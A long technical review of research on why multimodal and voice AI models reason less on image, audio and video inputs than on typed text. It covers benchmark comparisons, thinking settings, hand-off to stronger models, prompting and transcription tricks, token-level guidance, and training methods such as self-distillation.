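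StepFun's report gives Gemini 2.5 Flash's native audio model a score of 92% and a delay of 0.63 seconds, which looks wrong. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists 90.7% with a delay of 3.87 seconds with thinking on, and 68.6% with 0.63 seconds with thinking off. StepFun seems to have combined the thinking version's accuracy with the non-thinking version's speed.

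### Changing how much a voice model thinks

The leaderboard also lists several voice models at two or more thinking settings, all tested on the same questions.

| Model | Accuracy (%), less thinking | Accuracy (%), more thinking | Seconds to first audio, less thinking | Seconds to first audio, more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 71.8 | 96.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 86.8 | 95.8 | 0.97 | 1.21 |
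| GPT-Realtime-2.1 Mini | 62.7 | 74.7 | 0.85 | 4.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 71.3 | 96.6 | 0.96 | 2.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash native audio | 68.6 | 90.7 | 0.63 | 3.87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 91.7 | 97.7 | 1.18 | 1.35 |

Every model scored higher with more thinking, and GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live gained about 25 points. With 1,000 questions, chance would explain only a few points of the difference. GPT-Realtime-2 made most of its gain by the medium setting, where it scored 93.3%. The comparison is less exact for Gemini 3.8 Live because Google offers the extended-thinking version as a separately named model (Fortin and Schaeff, 2026, *Build real-time voice applications with Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.5 Transcribe*).

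These results are better evidence than the Audio Flamingo test because the models are strong enough to benefit from thinking. They show that thinking can help with spoken questions, but not whether a model choosing for itself would think less about speech than about text, since developers set how much these models thought. If an app runs GPT-Realtime-2 at its minimal setting to save time, its users will get worse reasoning because of that setting rather than the spoken input.

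Time to first audio can understate the wait for an answer, because the first words may only be "let me work that out". Published figures also differ. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported a delay of 2.33 seconds for GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort, about twice the leaderboard's current figure. Either the service became faster or the measurement changed.

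### Handing hard questions to another model

By July 2026, OpenAI had put a system much like LiveAnswer, called GPT-Live, into ChatGPT. It talks to the user, passes harder questions to a second model, and brings the result back into the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live*, the second model is GPT-5.5 Instant when the user selects the "instant" setting, and GPT-5.5 Thinking at the matching level of effort when the user selects "medium" or "high". Developers can also pair GPT-Live-1 with other models and tools in their own products, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

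In older designs, according to OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, the large language model couldn't start to reason until a small "turn detector" had detected that the user had finished speaking. GPT-Live listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need that detector.

After the change, ChatGPT's voice mode scored much higher on BrowseComp, the web-search benchmark from which VERA took its web questions. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* reports 75.2% for GPT-Live-1 at its high setting and 0.7% for the earlier Advanced Voice Mode. The earlier mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model (Willison, 2026), so people who compared ChatGPT's typed and spoken answers before the change were often comparing a new model with an old one.

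Delegation creates a new way to skip reasoning, because a voice model that fails to identify a question as hard may answer it at once instead of passing it to the stronger model. On Big Bench Audio, the two versions of GPT-Live-1 that Artificial Analysis lists score 90.1% and 89.0%, below GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort. Poor delegation is only one possible reason, since the leaderboard doesn't show how many questions they delegated.

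Voice systems have also lagged behind on longer tasks. QCon AI's *Benchmarking Voice Agents in the Wild* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, reports results on 278 tasks in which an agent must use tools during a conversation. GPT-5 with reasoning completed 85% of them in text. Leading voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio, and 26–38% with realistic problems such as background noise and interruptions. The typed and spoken scores again come from different models, but the lower range for realistic audio suggests that these problems themselves reduce completion rates.

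### Thinking while listening

A voice model can start to reason before the user has finished speaking, so that the user doesn't have to wait. Shih, Raj and colleagues (2025) tried this with Moshi, an open voice model, in *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* Moshi handles the user's speech, its own speech and a silent text channel in parallel, and produces 12.5 text tokens a second. The researchers trained it to write a transcript and a chain of thought in the text channel before it spoke its answer.

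When Moshi reasoned after the question ended, its accuracy rose from 30.2% to 77.7% on the easier ARC questions and from 8.7% to 16.1% on spoken GSM8K problems. Reasoning aloud worked about as well on GSM8K as reasoning in silent text, but it made the whole response about three times as long.

For an early start, the model needs to know when it has heard enough. In "What is the capital of France?", it can't do much before the last word. If the question goes on "is it New York or Paris?", it can begin before those options. Shih and colleagues measured this with a score they call question completeness:

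ζ(p) = 1 − D(X_N ‖ X_p) / D(X_N ‖ X₀)

Here X_p is the probability that a language model assigns to the correct reasoning and answer after the first *p* words of the question, and N is the number of words in the question. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last. During training, the chain of thought began at the first word where the score reached a chosen threshold, such as 0.75.

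Moshi was still reasoning after the question ended, so researchers trained it further to prefer short chains of thought that led to correct answers. On the easier ARC questions, this cut the gap between the end of the question and the start of the answer from 49.2 tokens to 12.0, or from about 3.9 seconds to 1. On GSM8K, the gap fell from 76.0 tokens to 48.6, or from about 6.1 seconds to 3.9. The paper's summary gives a 70% reduction, but the average over all six question sets is about 60%.

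Accuracy on the easier ARC questions rose slightly during this last stage, from 62.8% to 65.4%. Starting early still left it 12 points below the version that waited for the whole question.

These token counts measure waiting time, not the amount of reasoning. If a model did half its reasoning while the user was still asking the question, a researcher who counted only the tokens produced afterwards would underestimate how much it had reasoned.

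Shih and colleagues also noticed that the original Moshi, a model built for casual conversation, sometimes wrote or spoke reasoning steps without being asked. It reasoned aloud before several of its correct answers. When they trained it on GSM8K questions with bare answers, its accuracy fell from 8.7% to 3.5%, so the steps seem to have helped.

### Thinking while speaking

Other systems reason while they talk. One approach alternates short pieces of silent reasoning with short pieces of speech, so the model can work on the next step while the user hears the previous one. Shih and colleagues point out that the right length for each piece depends on the hardware, and that a model may say too much of its reasoning aloud and take longer to reach the answer.

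Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, ran reasoning and speech in parallel. A model with about 7 billion parameters reasons in text, while a much smaller one produces short spoken updates, first from the question alone and later from the reasoning so far. The system adds an update if the speech runs out before the reasoning is done, and cancels any queued updates if the reasoning finishes early.

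They compared three versions on spoken mathematics problems.

| Version | Single-step problems (%) | Multi-step problems (%) | Average (%) | Silence during reasoning (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 86.0 | 63.0 | 74.5 | – |
| Thinks, then speaks | 91.3 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 12.82 |
| Thinks while speaking | 91.6 | 83.6 | 87.6 | 0.36 |

The parallel version kept nearly all the accuracy gained from reasoning and removed almost all the silence. Its updates sometimes continued after the answer was ready, which added about 4.3 seconds. In a blind comparison on 50 multi-step problems, judges still preferred it to the silent version 85.3% of the time.

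This weakens the argument that a voice model has to commit to an answer as soon as it speaks, because it can start with words that commit it to very little. The updates do constrain it somewhat, because the system adds them to the model's context to keep the final answer consistent with them.

### Images and video

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 accept both text and images, so researchers can give one model the same question in both forms. Li and Shi (2026) did this in *Transcribe, Then Reason*, using made-up facts, such as the weight of a nonexistent device, so the models could not rely on memory. They put up to 48 facts on a page and asked for one number. Both models answered every question correctly, whether the page was text or a clear image. When the researchers shrank and blurred the image, accuracy with 48 facts fell to 25%.

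In a harder version, Gemini had to add six numbers scattered among 8 to 32 facts, with 80 trials for each form. It was right every time when the problems were given as text and 99% of the time when they were given as clear images. In Sun and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 also kept its accuracy when GSM8K problems were shown as images. However, Gemini's scores were so close to perfect that a small loss of reasoning would hardly have shown, and Li and Shi could not find a text version hard enough to make it fail.

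Claude, with its extended thinking turned off, did better with images, getting 100% of the sums right compared with 82.5% as text. All 14 of its errors on text were small arithmetic slips. Li and Shi suggest that reading from an image prompts Claude to write the numbers out before it adds them. Their tables give accuracy but not reply length, so this explanation remains a guess. It would also be the opposite of what Qwen3-VL-8B did, which was to write much less when GSM8K problems were images.

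A model can also be equally accurate on typed and pictured problems while using different amounts of reasoning. If Gemini used 800 thinking tokens for a typed sum and 200 for the same sum in an image, and got both right, the scores would be the same. Researchers would need its thinking-token counts for both versions to detect the difference.

Developers can limit how much these models think about audio, as they can with text. Li and Shi varied Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning budget by a factor of 256 while it reviewed long sources such as recorded lectures. More thinking hardly changed how much of the content the reviews covered. For one lecture, coverage rose from 77% to 81% with the largest budget, and reached 98% when Gemini transcribed the lecture first and reviewed the transcript in a second call. In Claude's adaptive mode, two requests with the same setting can get very different amounts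 of thinking.

The form of the input can also determine which system answers. When GPT-Live replaced Advanced Voice Mode, it did not support live video or screen sharing, according to DeepLearning.AI's *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*. Those features remained in the older voice modes. To show a worksheet on camera during a conversation, a user therefore had to use an older system, while a user who described the same problem aloud could get help from GPT-5.5. Any difference between their answers would come partly from using different models.

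### What hidden thinking keeps outsiders from measuring

If a summary of a model's thinking on the hiking problem includes only "calculated the remaining speed", readers can't tell whether the model misread the length of the trail, or whether it did the subtraction in words.

Token counts are still visible when the reasoning text is hidden, but a higher count doesn't always mean more reasoning. Suppose a model uses 300 thinking tokens on the typed hiking problem and 350 on an image of it. If it spent about 70 of the 350 copying out the question, only about 280 were left for solving the problem, fewer than for the typed version. Without the reasoning text, an outsider cannot make that correction.

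Spoken updates can also be misleading. In one of Ao and colleagues' examples, a woman has 7 goldfish and 12 catfish, and 15 fish are left after some cats visit her pond. The system began by saying that it needed to work out how many fish disappeared, a sentence it generated from the question before any reasoning. In its hidden reasoning, it then added 7 and 12, subtracted 15 and checked the result. A transcript of the speech would make the restated question look like the first step and leave out the check.

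The same problem affects research that relies on reading a model's thinking. When Li and Shi gave Gemini a larger reasoning budget, they found that it used the extra reasoning to plan its review and never transcribed the source. That finding depends on how complete the reasoning text they saw was, because a summary might describe the plan and omit a long transcript.

Outsiders can learn something about a model's reasoning by changing one thing at a time, such as the thinking setting, as Artificial Analysis did, or whether a voice model receives a question as speech or text. They can also time the reply. In VERA, GPT-5 took 4.5 seconds to start its reply at low effort and 35.9 seconds at high effort, so long delays probably reflect more thinking. But network traffic and speech recognition add to the delay, and a system that reasons while it talks can start immediately, however much reasoning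 remains.

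## Prompting experiments that try to bring the reasoning back

If adding one sentence to a prompt raises a model's accuracy from 31% to 87%, the model could already read and solve most of the problems, because the added sentence doesn't change its weights. A prompt that fails is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or may not have followed the instruction.

### Asking for steps inside the image

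Sun and colleagues printed "Please think step-by-step" in the GSM8K images, after the problem and the instruction about answer tags. They ran six open-weight models on all 1,319 problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Model | Text, no request | Image, no request | Image, with request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.56 | 30.71 | 86.96 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.79 | 8.11 | 73.24 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.01 | 42.53 | 70.58 |
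| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.48 | 24.79 | 40.41 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.30 | 95.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.07 | 94.92 | 95.07 |

Qwen3-VL-8B solved about 740 more problems with the request than without it. The two models that were already near 95% barely moved.

Pixtral's result has little to do with images, because without the request it did no better on typed problems. Measuring how far a request narrows the modality gap requires four scores: text and image, each with and without the request. Sun and colleagues give three, leaving out text with the request. The missing score hardly matters for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose gap would fall from 63 points to 13 even if the request raised its text accuracy to 100%. For InternVL3-8B, the gap could still be as large as 29 points, close to the original 35.

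InternVL3-8B's gain is also odd because the model already wrote about 142 words per image without the request. With the request, it may have worked more carefully or spent fewer words copying out the problem, but Sun and colleagues give no reply lengths for these runs. They call the comparison descriptive because the runs with the request also used different decoding and rendering. In their font tests, rendering alone changed accuracy by up to 38 points, so it could explain a gain of 16 or 28 points, but probably not one of 56 or 65.

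Printing a request in an image helps only if the model treats the words as an instruction. In *Cure or Poison?*, Wang, Wang and Cai (2025) printed questions, such as whether a photo contained a backpack, in a white strip below the photo. With no typed question, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.3%. Two older models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, tended to describe the photo instead of answering. Given a typed instruction to answer the question in the image, both models answered yes 99% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 84.0% and 74.4% to about 55%. A blank strip made almost no difference, so the printed words caused the fall.

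### A request that often failed

In Omni×R, Gemini 1.5 Flash received a typed request to think step by step and still skipped the steps for nearly half of the images and most of the videos. Chen and colleagues did not run the test without this request, so the request may have helped somewhat. Flash's replies without reasoning still used the answer phrase that the prompt asked for, so it seems to have followed the instruction about format but not the one about reasoning.

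Sun and colleagues used different models and questions, and put the request inside the image, so we can't tell why the request worked so much better for Qwen3-VL-8B. The wording or placement may matter a lot. Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 40% of the GSM8K images with Sun and colleagues' request, but 82% of the similar GSM-Symbolic images with van Sprang and colleagues' prompt.

### Transcribing the question first

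Chen and colleagues also had each model transcribe the question, then answer from its own transcript in a second call that included the usual request for steps (extract-then-answer). The question is text in the second call, so the model may answer it as it normally answers typed questions.

The paper's main table exaggerates how much extract-then-answer prompting helps the Gemini and Claude models, because it compares direct answers on the original images with extract-then-answer results on the clearer layout. A later table gives both scores for both layouts.

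| Model | Original layout, direct (%) | Original layout, extract-then-answer (%) | Clearer layout, direct (%) | Clearer layout, extract-then-answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.3 | 68.7 | 64.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.3 | 61.3 | 43.6 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 26.9 | 36.4 | 33.5 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 18.8 | 26.6 | 28.9 | 48.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 9.9 | 24.9 | 19.1 | 43.2 |
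| GPT-4o | 60.1 | 66.7 | 65.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5 | 58.4 | 52.1 | 61.7 |

On the original images, Flash gained 25.0 points rather than the 31.8 that the main table implies, and Opus gained 9.5 rather than 35.7. Every model still gained with both layouts, and with the clearer layout, Flash came within two points of its score on typed questions.

Restoring missing steps can't fully explain the gains, because Opus and Sonnet also improved, even though their reasoning-path rates were already 100% on the original images. Separating reading from solving seems to help in itself.

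The method also helped with synthetic speech, raising Pro's score by 13.3 points and Flash's by 9.7. On the synthetic videos, Flash rose from 15.1% to 42.8% and GPT-4o-mini from 18.6% to 59.3%, but GPT-4o fell from 53.1% to 25.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to failed extractions, which they counted by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "unable to extract". These failures occurred in more than 46.8% of the samples, but they probably don't explain the whole fall. Even if GPT-4o got all of those questions wrong, it got only about 47% of the others right, which is below the 53.1% it scored when it answered directly. Some of its other transcripts were probably incomplete or wrong.

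GPT-4o had answered more than half of the same videos correctly without transcribing them, so it could read many of them, and its apologies are poor evidence of what it could see.

### Transcripts of real recordings

On the 100 questions from YouTube clips, the results were mixed.

| Model | Image, direct | Image, extract | Audio, direct | Audio, extract | Video, direct | Video, extract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
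| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78 | 79 | 71 | 55 | 64 | 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65 | 65 | 64 | 51 | 53 | 73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41 | 63 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 39 | 52 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33 | 51 | – | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 79 | – | – | 73 | 66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 70 | – | – | 66 | 63 |

Both Gemini models did worse on audio when they transcribed it first, by 16 and 13 points. Chen and colleagues suggest that noise and redundancy in real recordings caused the drop. The real recordings are also much longer than the synthetic ones, averaging 140 seconds against 32, so a transcript is more likely to leave something out. They conclude that models can't rely on this method for real material. That conclusion is too broad for images and video, since Flash gained 20 points on video and all three Claude models gained at least 13 on images.

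Newer models seem to gain less from transcribing first. In van Sprang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini gained about one point on each of four question sets, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed by no more than 1.3 points on any of them. DeepSeek-VL2-Small lost 13.1 points on MMLU and 12.8 on ARC.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gained 9.1 points on GSM-Symbolic but was still about 20 points below its score on text. On the equation puzzles it lost 5.3 points, or only eight of the 150 puzzles. Because reading errors were excluded and the models were already asked for steps, transcription could do little to improve most of these models' scores.

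### One reply or two calls

Sun and colleagues tried transcription in one reply and in two calls, without asking for steps. The table gives GSM8K accuracy in percent.

| Model | Image, direct | Transcribe and solve, one reply | Transcribe, then solve, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.51 | 77.86 | 68.16 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.30 | 95.60 | 94.47 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 94.92 | 66.41 | 96.13 |
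| InternVL3-8B | 42.53 | 73.92 | 87.87 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.71 | 56.94 | 94.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.79 | 20.09 | 20.17 |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.11 | 75.89 | 55.12 |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38 points higher when it transcribed and solved the problem in separate calls than when it was asked to do both in one reply. If it did transcribe the problem first in the one-reply version, it already had the question as ordinary text tokens, so having the question in that form isn't enough to match the two-call score. The image was still part of its input, which may have kept it answering briefly. The one-reply prompt may also have interfered, because it included transcription guidelines that cast the model as a text-recognition system and told it not to interpret what it read. A model that followed them closely would have had trouble solving anything in the same reply.

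Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored about 20% with two calls, the same as on the original text. Turning an image back into text can only restore the model's performance on text, which was poor for this model until it was prompted to reason step by step.

GPT-5.2's results are harder to explain. It solved about 96% of the problems from either the original text or the image, but only 68% from its own transcripts. It can copy text well enough for programming, since it still scored 100% on HumanEval with two calls. Sun and colleagues don't explain the drop, but the GSM8K transcripts may have changed or omitted the instruction about answer tags, causing the scoring program to miss correct answers.

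Pixtral's two-call results are just as erratic. On GSM8K it did far better from its transcripts than from the original text, but on HumanEval its score fell from 47.56% with images to zero with two calls. Across MMLU, ARC, GPQA and GSM8K, transcribing and answering in one reply matched or beat the direct answer in 16 of 28 comparisons, and using two calls did so in 20.

### Moving only the instruction

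Chen and colleagues tested whether the form of the request alone matters. They left the MMLU-Pro questions as text and moved only the instruction to reason into another modality.

| Form of the instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro (%) | Gemini 1.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.5 | 69.9 |
| Video | 76.1 | 66.8 |
| Audio | 74.1 | 68.3 |
| Image | 74.1 | 66.9 |

Accuracy fell by 1.4 to 3.4 points, far less than when the question itself moved. Chen and colleagues think the models treated the instruction as noise and mostly ignored it. If so, the models must have reasoned without being asked, as many do with typed questions. They may instead have read or heard the instruction and followed it. Reasoning-path rates for these runs, or a run with no instruction, would help show which explanation is right.

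Other models perform much worse with spoken instructions. Züfle, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Do What I Say*, recorded people giving instructions for nine language tasks and compared the recordings with typed versions. In transcription, Qwen2.5-Omni's word error rate rose from 12.6% with typed instructions to 17.1% with spoken ones, and Phi-4-Multimodal's rose from 16.7% to 332%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words the model adds. A separate speech recogniser had a word error rate of only about 13% on the instructions, so the recordings were mostly clear enough to understand. When the model had to reply in speech, spoken instructions worked about as well as typed ones.

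A spoken instruction can also make a model easier to mislead. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) used a synthetic voice for the instruction before each question and left the question audio unchanged. It reports that GPT-4o-mini's score for being misled on GSM8K, under pressure towards a wrong answer, rose from 2.19 to 14.43, and Qwen2-Audio's from 40.50 to 79.59. Neither of these two studies measured whether models wrote out steps.

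### What a transcript leaves out

Extract-then-answer suits Omni×R and GSM8K images because those questions began as text, so a perfect transcript recovers the original question. A photograph of a street has no original text, so someone has to describe it, and the description may leave out the detail that the question is about. For example, "a ball rolls off a table" doesn't give the ball's speed, and a song's lyrics don't show when the drums come in.

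Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines what a speech transcript loses as

ΔI = I(A; Y) − I(T; Y)

Here A is the audio, T is the transcript and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The difference is close to zero for questions about facts or topics, and larger when the answer depends on tone of voice, as with sarcasm. It can't be negative if the transcript comes only from the audio. So when transcription raises a model's accuracy, it has put information from the audio into a form that the model uses better, without adding any.

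Billa compared speech models with pipelines in which a speech recogniser, Whisper, passed its transcript to a language model. For one speech model, Ultravox, the pipeline used the same language model that Ultravox contains. When both systems put a news story in the wrong category, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Speech seems to have made little difference to how Ultravox handled this task.

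Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 68.1% on sarcasm in television clips, compared with 60.0% for a pipeline with a different language model. On emotion, both scored about 52%, and the three open-weight speech models did worse than the pipeline. A recording may contain useful information about tone that a model fails to use.

In *ThinkOmni* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-Omni-7B wrote a detailed caption of each image or recording, and a text-only reasoning model answered from the caption. Accuracy was lower than when Qwen2.5-Omni answered by itself, falling from 66.8% to 61.0% on visual mathematics, from 71.5% to 59.7% on audio, and from 42.1% to 32.3% on questions that combine images with sound. Guan and colleagues point out that information flows only one way, so the reasoning model can't get details that the caption left out. Some of the loss may also come from using a different model to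 answer.

### Guiding the model token by token

ThinkOmni combines an omni-modal model with a text-only reasoning model while they generate a reply, and needs no retraining. The omni-modal model receives the picture or sound throughout, so the method doesn't rely on a caption, and the reasoning model influences which token comes next.

Before each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. In its basic form, ThinkOmni combines three sets of scores:

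z = M_O(x, O) + α[M_R(x) − M_O(x)]

M_O is the omni-modal model, M_R is the reasoning model, x is the text so far, and O is the image, video or audio. The part in brackets captures how the reasoning model's continuation of the text would differ from the omni-modal model's when neither has access to O, and α sets the weight of that difference.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the omni-modal model scores "First" at 2 and "Answer" at 4 with the picture, and at 1 and 3 without it. The reasoning model scores them at 5 and 1. With α set to 1, "First" gets 2 + (5 − 1) = 6 and "Answer" gets 4 + (1 − 3) = 2. "First" now has the higher score, so the reply starts with a step instead of an answer.

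If α is fixed, a high value makes the system describe things that aren't in the picture, and a low one gives too little help with reasoning, so the full method sets α separately for each token. It measures how much the reasoning model changes the predictions and subtracts how much the picture or sound changes them. α is set to the result, or to zero if the result is negative. The method also adds (1 − α)[M_O(x, O) − M_O(x)] to the scores, which gives the picture or sound more weight when α is low.

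With Qwen3-8B as the guide, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved on all six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Material | Alone (%) | Guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | Visual mathematics | 66.8 | 70.2 |
| MathVision | Visual mathematics | 25.0 | 32.9 |
| MathVerse | Visual mathematics | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| MMAU | Speech, sounds and music | 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Daily-Omni | Video with sound | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| OmniBench | Images with sound | 42.1 | 43.6 |

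The gains on the last two are small enough to be chance, but Guan and colleagues found some improvement in all 36 combinations of three omni-modal models, two guides and six benchmarks. They report accuracy, not how often the models wrote out steps, and the benchmarks have no text versions of their questions. We therefore don't know whether guidance restored reasoning the models had skipped or improved reasoning they already wrote.

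Guidance can't fix poor perception. In one failure, the system misidentified when a drum kit came in. In another, it correctly read 400 ml as the highest marking on a beaker, then wrongly inferred from a 600 ml label that part of the beaker was out of view. Generating each token also took 2.88 times as long as with Qwen2.5-Omni alone. The two models must share a vocabulary, and the method needs their raw scores, so it suits open-weight models better than commercial ones that return only text.

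## Training experiments on how reasoning is lost and restored

Unlike a prompt, which affects a single reply, training changes what a model does when nobody asks for steps. The most common explanation for skipped reasoning is that models learned from examples with short answers to questions about images and audio. Sun and colleagues seem to share this view, since they advise developers to train models on long reasoning about images instead of relying on short answers.

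### Short answers in the training data

As early as 2023, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, a paper on the open model LLaVA, warned that ambiguous prompts paired with short answers can "overfit an LLM behaviorally to short-form answers", even in ordinary conversation about a picture. The remedy was to add "Answer the question using a single word or phrase" to questions with short answers, so that the model learned to be brief only when told to. *ALLaVA* (2024) raised a similar concern about Vision-FLAN, a collection of 191 visual tasks whose answers were often a word or a short phrase.

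Later datasets include worked solutions, but those for images can still be much shorter than those for text. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports an average of 821.5 tokens per solution in Vision-R1, an image dataset, and 8,207.8 in DeepMath, a text-only one. Some of this difference is because the image problems were easier, with a pass rate of 96.0% compared with 75.0% for the text problems.

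Some developers now deliberately train models to be brief. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft model trained on a mixture of worked solutions and direct answers, each labelled with its type. Its developers wanted quick answers to simple visual questions and reasoning on hard ones. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers of the Swiss model of that name chose which text questions should come with reasoning. A version of the model that didn't reason tried each checkable question eight times, and the developers added written reasoning only if it failed every time. They were selective because reasoning examples raised mathematics scores by 7 to 18 points but lowered instruction-following scores by 12 to 14. The drop was mostly because about a quarter of the model's reasoning fell into repetition.

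### Training the same model on short and long answers

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) came close to directly testing whether short training examples cause short replies. In *Improve Vision Language Model Chain-of-thought Reasoning*, they trained one 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model on different kinds of answers to the same questions.

They took questions about charts, documents, diagrams and photographs, each with a short human answer. GPT-4o wrote a rationale leading to each answer, and they discarded any that reached a different answer, which left 193,000 examples. The short answers were usually under 5 tokens, and the rationales about 100. They then trained versions of the model on the short answers, the rationales or both. A baseline version learned only the two reply formats, from a few hundred examples. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks when the prompt asked for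 a direct answer and when it asked for a reason first.

| Training data | Direct answer (%) | Reason first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Formats only | 65.5 | 62.7 |
| Short answers | 71.1 | 65.6 |
| Rationales | 69.7 | 73.2 |
| Both | 72.8 | 74.4 |

Training on short answers improved direct answers by 5.6 points and reasoned ones by 2.9. On the tests where calculation matters most, reasoned answers rose only from 71.2% to 71.8% on ChartQA (charts) and fell from 40.3% to 38.6% on MathVista (visual mathematics). The same model trained with rationales reached 82.2% on ChartQA and 49.2% on MathVista. The rationale set also contained 16,000 extra visual mathematics examples, which may account for part of the MathVista gain.

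So practising answers alone doesn't teach a model to reason well about images. But every test prompt told the model whether to reason, so the experiment measured how well it reasoned when asked, not whether it would skip steps when left to choose. The questions also had no text versions, so we can't tell whether short-answer training would have affected reasoning about images more than reasoning about text.

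### Length habits that depend on the task

Lin and colleagues found that the length of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's replies varied with the type of image question, which doesn't fit a general habit of answering images briefly. The model averaged 511 tokens on MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures, and 73 on MMBench, which tests general understanding of images. They call this tendency a prior, meaning a habit the model brings to each new question, and suggest that it comes from large-scale pre-training.

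If they are right, the habit may depend on what kind of task an image resembles. A GSM8K problem in black type on a white page looks like a text-reading exercise, which models usually answer in a few words. This would explain why Qwen3-VL-8B wrote much less for GSM8K images than for MMMU-Pro, but it is a guess, because Lin and colleagues didn't vary the pre-training data.

They built on the habit by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose between short and long thinking. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer earned 1 point for being correct. It also earned 1 point for opening with the label that matched the model's usual reply length on that question, or half a point for opening with the wrong label.

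| Benchmark | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 68.2 | 75.6 | 205 | 184 |
| MathVision | 25.1 | 30.2 | 511 | 446 |
| ScienceQA | 84.0 | 87.2 | 156 | 98 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 80.8 | 83.8 | 145 | 104 |

The trained model was more accurate and wrote less on all four, so output can get shorter during training without the model losing useful reasoning.

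### Self-distillation

Sun and colleagues trained models to answer images the way they already answered text. In ordinary distillation, one model learns from another's outputs. Here the same model played both parts:

1. It answered typed training questions, and the researchers saved its replies.
2. They discarded the replies with wrong final answers.
3. They replaced each typed question with an image of the same words.
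4. They trained the model to produce the saved reply when given the image.

For example, if the hiking problem had been in the training set, the model would have received a picture of it and learned to write its own 593 characters of working. The training used about 7,000 questions from either GSM8K or MMLU. It left the vision encoder unchanged and adjusted the language model with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A GSM8K run took about two hours on one GPU.

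Qwen3-VL-8B's score on GSM8K images rose from 30.71% to 92.72%, close to its score on text. The table shows this result and several others. "Words" is the average number of words in a reply to an image.

| Model and training set | Test | Text accuracy (%) | Image accuracy (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | GSM8K | 93.56 → 94.09 | 30.71 → 92.72 | 3.7 → 109.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | MMLU | 78.44 → 75.49 | 71.01 → 72.70 | 7.7 → 40.2 |
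| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | MMLU | 78.44 → 72.20 | 71.01 → 71.73 | 7.7 → 258.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | ARC | 91.72 → 91.21 | 91.04 → 91.55 | 3.5 → 211.0 |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | MMLU | 59.83 → 75.16 | 33.93 → 68.00 | 122.3 → 77.7 |
| InternVL3-8B, MMLU | MMLU | 59.83 → 73.60 | 33.93 → 72.45 | 122.3 → 201.1 |

Longer replies helped Qwen3-VL-8B a lot on arithmetic but hardly at all on other tasks. After training on MMLU, it wrote about 33 times as much for MMLU images and 60 times as much for ARC images, but its scores rose by only 0.72 points and half a point, respectively. The model had been skipping steps on those questions too, but this had barely lowered its scores.

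The same MMLU run shows why a smaller modality gap can be misleading. The gap shrank from 7.43 points to 0.47, but about nine-tenths of that came from a fall in text accuracy, from 78.44% to 72.20%. Text accuracy fell even though the model's replies to typed MMLU questions had grown from 38.7 words to 262.1. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the fall as the one exception to their finding that training largely preserved text performance.

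A model is unlikely to start writing 262-word replies by imitating replies of about 39 words, so the saved MMLU replies used for training were probably much longer than the model's usual ones. The prompt used to produce them may have included an instruction to reason step by step. If so, the models learned a new way to answer from the MMLU runs instead of carrying over their ordinary behaviour on text.

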